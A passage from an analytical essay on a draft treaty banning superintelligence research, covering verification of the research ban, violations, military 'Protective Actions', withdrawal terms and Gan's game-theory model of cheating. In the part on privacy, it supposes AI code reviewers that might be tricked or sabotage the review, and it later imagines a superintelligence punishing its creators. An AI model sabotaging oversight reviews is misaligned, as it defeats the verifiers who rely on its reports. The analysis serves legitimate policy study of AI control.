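But outside intelligence often cannot establish what is happening in a closed building. A government might keep inspectors out because it was training a banned model, or because the building housed its codebreakers. Other Parties would know even less, since the CTB's duty to share everything covers only the United States and China. They would have to take an accusation by either country largely on trust, and if both cheated, nobody else could force an inspection of either.

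### A ban on research

Article VIII restricts research that would bring ASI closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. It can also extend to approaches other than machine learning, which might need far less computing power. The CTB classifies this research as Controlled, which may continue under monitoring, or Banned. Parties may not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist Banned research.

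Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities. The boundary will often be unclear, because a technique that speeds up the training of a drug-discovery model may do the same for a chatbot.

Under Article IX, each Party sets up an agency to keep in touch with researchers, punish violations and take reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields, and could place auditors in former AI companies. The CTB could monitor these researchers' employment. Under the September version (*Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), their "whereabouts" would also have been monitored, and the interviewers and auditors would have been the agency's own.

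The closest precedent for the interviews is the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. It gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared nuclear material and lets them question a site's operators, whose answers they can compare with the material they find. Similarly, the OPCW's team in Syria collected 19 samples and about 6,000 documents as well as interviewing experts. A new training method, however, may leave no evidence beyond some code and a few people's memories. The draft also lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and someone working on a secret state project would be unlikely to confess in front of one of that state's officials.

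Employment is easier to check, and the draft cites a more encouraging precedent for it. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work to make them less tempted to sell their skills. Many AI researchers would lose their jobs under the agreement, so offering them similar peaceful work might prevent more banned research than monitoring alone.

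How intrusive this monitoring becomes depends on how many people inspectors must follow. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names in the published credits of six AI models, and from this estimated that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think only a few hundred of these are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Wider definitions would include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, the million who work for the main hardware companies, and possibly tens of millions with basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of 5,000 specialists, but tracking tens of millions of people would be mass surveillance.

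### What eight chips can do

Hardware limits are less effective at stopping research than at stopping large training runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computation and hardware it took to develop each one. A limit of eight H100s, half the capacity that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, would still have allowed about half of the innovations.

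All the training reported in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation needed to reach the Monitored Threshold. At the speed the draft assumes, a single H100 could repeat that training in roughly 11 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

These estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully. Experiments are also growing, and if Barnett's trends continue, developing the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s by 2028, well above the declaration threshold.

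Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher also cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the benefits of several major innovations depend on the size of the training run. A hidden group might therefore find promising ideas in small experiments but need a larger cluster to learn which ones work at scale. If it used a declared cluster, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method in its code. Inspectors would not see the code if the group ran it in a secret data centre, and a more efficient method would let that data centre be smaller.

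### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's June 2026 paper is the fullest attempt to work out how governments could verify the research ban. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own data centres, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources who may act from conviction. It then lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and informally ranks those within each group.

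| Target | Number | Ranked highest | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations, lie detection |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review with the help of AI | Resident auditors, monitoring of work devices, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Checks on what people use AI models for, lists of approved models |
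| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Better security for algorithms and data |

The list contains 28 options to investigate, five of which are not verification in the usual sense. A few options could start quickly, such as whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements from employees that their organisation is obeying the ban. Others still need substantial research, especially methods for monitoring chips.

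Scher expects the law itself to deter much of the banned research, because most people and companies obey bans and investors would avoid an illegal field. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

At the historical rate of progress, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, this would take 25 years with effort at 10% of its earlier level, and 250 years at 1%. The draft's limits could then remain effective for much of a long halt. But progress might slow less than effort, because the people who carried on would include the most determined, some with government backing, and AI systems could replace many of those who stopped.

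Because of that last possibility, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. As long as AI research needs both chips and rare human experts, verifiers can look for either. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. The draft's estimates of how many researchers matter would then be of little use. AI agents already do some of this research, so looking for experts would already be somewhat less effective under an agreement signed now.

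Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence services offer the best chance of finding covert projects, and that automated checks would work best for declared organisations, but is uncertain how easy verification would be overall. The draft needs more certainty than this, because its authors say that chip controls would fail without the research ban.

### Privacy, free speech and nuclear secrecy

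Under these measures, governments would question scientists, follow their careers and search their work for forbidden ideas. Scher warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. To reduce the intrusion, Scher proposes that AI systems review code and show human inspectors only what looks like a violation. This requires AI reviewers that nobody can trick and that do not sabotage the review.

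Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that the alternative, eventually having to monitor home computers, would be worse. They want the ban to be narrow, with negligible effects outside AI. In response to concerns about authoritarianism, they argue that the present race is the greater threat because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. They suggest safeguards such as multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

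The comparison with the AI race is persuasive only to someone who thinks controllable superintelligence may come soon, and it does not address what a government might do with its new powers during a halt lasting decades. American surveillance shows that such powers are feasible, but not that adding to them is safe. Multilateral control would give some protection against one government's abuses, though under this agreement the United States and China would largely hold that control.

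American law is a more immediate obstacle, because the First Amendment would still bind the government after it joined a treaty. The draft's main precedent for the research ban is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that enforcing a similar scheme for AI research would probably amount to a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. It had evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, but as of September 2025 there had been no comparable demonstration for AI.

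Courts have hardly tested the nuclear rule either. In 1979 a federal court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article that purported to explain how to build a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then printed a letter on the subject, the government dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never ruled. The episode is a weak precedent for the law and shows how easily information spreads once several people have it.

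American rulemaking can also be too slow. An ordinary new regulation can require up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and a final review of up to 90 days. A thirty-day emergency change by the Director-General could lapse before it became American law. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from much of this process, and existing exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs might also help.

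Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get, so preventing the spread of nuclear weapons doesn't depend on secrecy alone. AI secrecy would have no such backup, because someone with a forbidden training method could try it on a small set of chips that the agreement lets anyone own.

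## Handling violations, withdrawal and states outside the agreement

If an inspection, satellite imagery or an informant suggests a violation, the first step under Article XI is to ask the accused government about it. Any Party can raise a concern about another, but must also tell the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused Party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The CWC allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues halved the period because AI can change so quickly. They say even five days may be too long.

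If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining Party can go to the Council, which may share what it knows, ask the CTB for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring or restrict the Party's AI activities
- make the Party give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures such as sabotage, seizure and military strikes

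Article XI sets deadlines for the accused Party but none for the Council. It also lets an accused Council member vote on its own case, so the United States or China could block a finding or penalty against itself, just as it could block a challenge inspection. The September 2025 version, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, used majority voting, so no single government could have blocked these decisions. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council could take serious cases to the United Nations, as the CWC's council can, but the United States and China also have vetoes in the UN Security Council.

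### Protective Actions

Article XII allows any Party to take Protective Actions, without a prior finding or vote, if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing ASI in breach of the agreement or imminently intends to. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. The commentary expresses the hope that Parties will wait for a ruling, but they are not required to.

The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the Party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. It must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The action must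 end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the Party decides the threat has abated.

Other Parties may not retaliate against an action that meets these requirements or treat it as aggression. If the Council finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the penalties in Article XI. But if the United States bombed a data centre in another country, it could block that finding too. There would then be no ruling on whether the strike met the requirements, so it would be unclear whether the ban on retaliation applied.

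The presumption in Article II also lowers the standard of evidence. An attacker would need evidence of an illegal training run, but not of an intention to build ASI. Evidence that a company had slightly exceeded the limit on post-training would be enough. Bombing the company's offices would clearly be disproportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the response was proportionate.

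Most arms control agreements leave threats of this kind unstated. Scher and colleagues made theirs explicit because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when the consequences are clear. Putting the threat in writing also let them attach conditions to it.

### Leaving the agreement

The agreement has no end date. Under Article XV, a Party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the CWC. During that year, it must help the CTB and Council members confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them. The draft counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, including smartphone chips, so a country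 with a large electronics industry could lose much of it. A Party that withdraws would still be exposed to Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues found nothing this strict in earlier treaties and admit that it would be hard to enforce. They cite North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which shows that states can punish a country for what it does after leaving a treaty. But the sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme, and the case is not a precedent for using force against a state that has left.

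The draft agreement would depend on the United States and China continuing to want it, and it might not survive if either left. Two arms control treaties between the United States and Russia depended on both countries in the same way. The INF Treaty, like the draft agreement, had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

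Article XV makes no special provision for a Council member that leaves. That member would apparently keep its veto during its year of notice, including over where its own chips should go. If the Council had not expanded by the time it left, the other power would be the only member left and could run the agreement alone.

Scher and colleagues also describe three stronger deterrents to withdrawal, which they left out of the draft treaty's articles. The United States and China could install kill switches in covered clusters so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could require licences that several countries had to keep renewing. Or countries could put their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

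These methods could disable chips without a military attack, but either government could also use a kill switch as a weapon, for instance to cripple the other's AI industry in a crisis over Taiwan. A hacker might do the same at any time. Article VII already lists a milder version among its monitoring methods, a remote switch controlled by the Council. Both powers would have to agree to use that switch, so it could disable a third country's chips, but neither power could use it against the other.

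### States that never join

Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. They would also need the CTB's authorisation to sell those countries other advanced chips or the equipment to make them. The agreement would therefore affect those countries' ordinary electronics trade as well as their AI industries.

According to the commentary, non-Parties could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, because inspectors would monitor those chips. The Parties could end this access later if necessary. Such rentals seem to conflict with Article I, which allows only Parties to operate such chips.

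The agreement encourages Parties to look for dangerous AI projects in non-Party countries but does not require them to. As MIRI points out, Parties have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders either. They are only required to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures that others take.

The main incentive to join is that members could own and make AI chips under supervision without fear of attack. Scher and colleagues expect this, along with security benefits and pressure from the United States and China, including sanctions if necessary, to bring in nearly every country. Cloud access weakens the incentive, because a country that only wants to run existing AI models could rent chips and avoid inspections. But it also gives that country less reason to build its own data centres, which probably matters more for preventing ASI.

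India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. The NPT has survived these failures, but under the draft's assumptions a single ASI built outside the agreement could kill everyone.

### The law on pre-emptive force

The UN Charter generally forbids states from using force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers think this right covers attacks that are about to happen. They often cite an 1842 letter by the American politician Daniel Webster, who wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

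Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and its developers may expect it to benefit everyone. Article XII nevertheless relies on Article 51, on the grounds that ASI could emerge too quickly and do too much damage for states to wait. This would extend self-defence from deliberate attacks to possible accidents. A government convinced that such an accident would kill everyone might accept the argument, but governments could use similar reasoning to justify attacks on many other dangerous technologies.

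The legal case for using force is somewhat stronger against a Party, which accepted Article XII when it joined. But the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties, so it is doubtful that states can agree to set aside its ban on force. A non-Party has not accepted Article XII, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent. Article XII could stop Parties from objecting to a strike on a non-Party, but it could not make the strike legal.

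Non-Parties may have duties under general international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law already requires states to cooperate against the threat from AI, and that this duty would help a state defend its AI restrictions against a legal challenge. Even if that is right, a duty to cooperate does not entitle other states to bomb a country that refuses. The Security Council could authorise force, and its binding decisions apply to all UN members. But Britain, France or Russia could veto such a decision even if the United States and China agreed.

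Sabotage is easier to justify. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers American cyber operations against China's AI data and concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations would probably not amount to a use of force. If so, an attacker would not have to claim self-defence, although other legal limits would still apply. Many commentators think that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, did amount to a use of force, but no state has said so.

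### Iraq and Iran

Scher and colleagues cite two countries as precedents for Protective Actions that include military force. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in 1998 over its failure to cooperate. The inspectors left before the bombing began, and inspections did not resume for four years.

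The draft does not discuss the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States led partly because of intelligence that Iraq still had banned weapons. The invading states found no stockpiles. They had judged the evidence themselves, as attacking states would under Article XII.

Iran has faced almost every measure in Article XII. The Security Council imposed sanctions and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. The United States and Israel reportedly created the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined the bombing nine days later.

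These strikes did not settle the dispute. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes a much larger American and Israeli attack on 28 February 2026, two days after talks that both sides had agreed to continue. The attack killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and a strike on a girls' primary school reportedly killed nearly a hundred children. The dispute was still unresolved in June, when the IAEA's board passed its resolution against Iran. Article XII would rule out an attack aimed at changing a government, but it has no way to stop a narrowly targeted campaign from growing into one.

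Iran also struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that commercial data centres can sometimes be lawful targets if they support military AI. That reasoning would not cover a data centre training a banned model for civilian use.

Scher and colleagues think states could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage, but the Gulf strikes give some reason for doubt. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that some banks in the United Arab Emirates had outages and that Amazon advised customers to move their operations elsewhere. Article V would reduce this problem by encouraging Parties to keep AI chips apart from other computers, although an attack could still interrupt permitted AI services.

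### Confronting a nuclear power

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, so an attack on a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war. A government that was already breaking the agreement could not be relied on to keep its promise not to retaliate.

This danger may exist without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major AI powers already deter each other from seeking dominance, because each could sabotage the others' projects by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If they are right, Article XII would set rules for a threat that already exists.

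According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and has the means to sabotage them. The draft would help with both by bringing chips into known facilities. But it would not help much with a hidden project, and the threat of a military strike is credible only if the attacker would risk nuclear retaliation. Sabotage therefore seems more realistic than bombing when the violator is a nuclear power.

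Under the exit terms, a great power would be promising to disable one of its most valuable industries if it ever withdrew, while its rival kept its own. Scher and colleagues expect governments to accept an agreement like this only once their leaders understand the risk of extinction. Leaders who believed that ASI would kill everyone would have little reason to value the freedom to build it. But a later government that thought it could control ASI would see the terms differently and could refuse to hand over its chips. The other power would then have to choose between accepting the refusal and risking war.

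Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, also thinks that the apparent rewards of building ASI would make any agreement vulnerable to cheating. Manheim proposes a widely endorsed public norm that cheats should lose more than they gain. A future superintelligence that had learned this norm and cared about it might refuse to reward its creators, or even punish them. That possibility might worry a government that expected its ASI to share human values, but the norm would not control an ASI that didn't share them. Manheim accepts that the norm would not be enough by itself.

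### Acting in time

The deadlines in Article XI are short for diplomacy, but a large data centre could exceed the Strict Threshold before they pass. At the speed the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in the 36 hours allowed for acknowledging a complaint, more than any model before GPT-4 used in training. In the five days allowed for an explanation, they could perform 4.3 × 10^25, or 43 times the threshold. A cluster would need fewer than about 2,300 H100s to stay below the threshold for all five days.

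One banned training run would probably not produce ASI, since the draft deliberately sets its limits below the level MIRI considers dangerous. A Party can also act sooner in an emergency, but this makes it more likely that someone will attack before the accused government can explain a false alarm.

The time available to respond may also shrink as the agreement goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving AI, one of them six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The gap in ability between their AI systems stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close it by cheating. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader must detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

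Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating without a response. If monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of escaping detection for w months is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as:

1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a minimum response time of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months, and from then on adequate monitoring costs either country more than it gains.

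| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

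These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence for their true values and assumed that every detection is accurate and public. The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. It counts overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, although under the same assumptions the leader could restart later and still reach the most advanced level first. Even when cheating is not worthwhile on average, it would succeed 68% of the time.

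The draft's cap on chip production addresses the growth in computing power that shrinks the response time. If that growth stopped, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling. The draft allows modest growth, so the catch-up time would still fall, but more slowly. Better algorithms could also shorten it, so the research ban would have to work as well.

Gan's agreement depends on each country's threat to resume AI development if the other cheats. Gan also replaces the chosen risks with those from the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, the leading country would at first rather wait than resume development. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4. Governments that accepted the draft's view of ASI would fear a race at least as much, so they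 could not credibly threaten to start one. They would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force instead.
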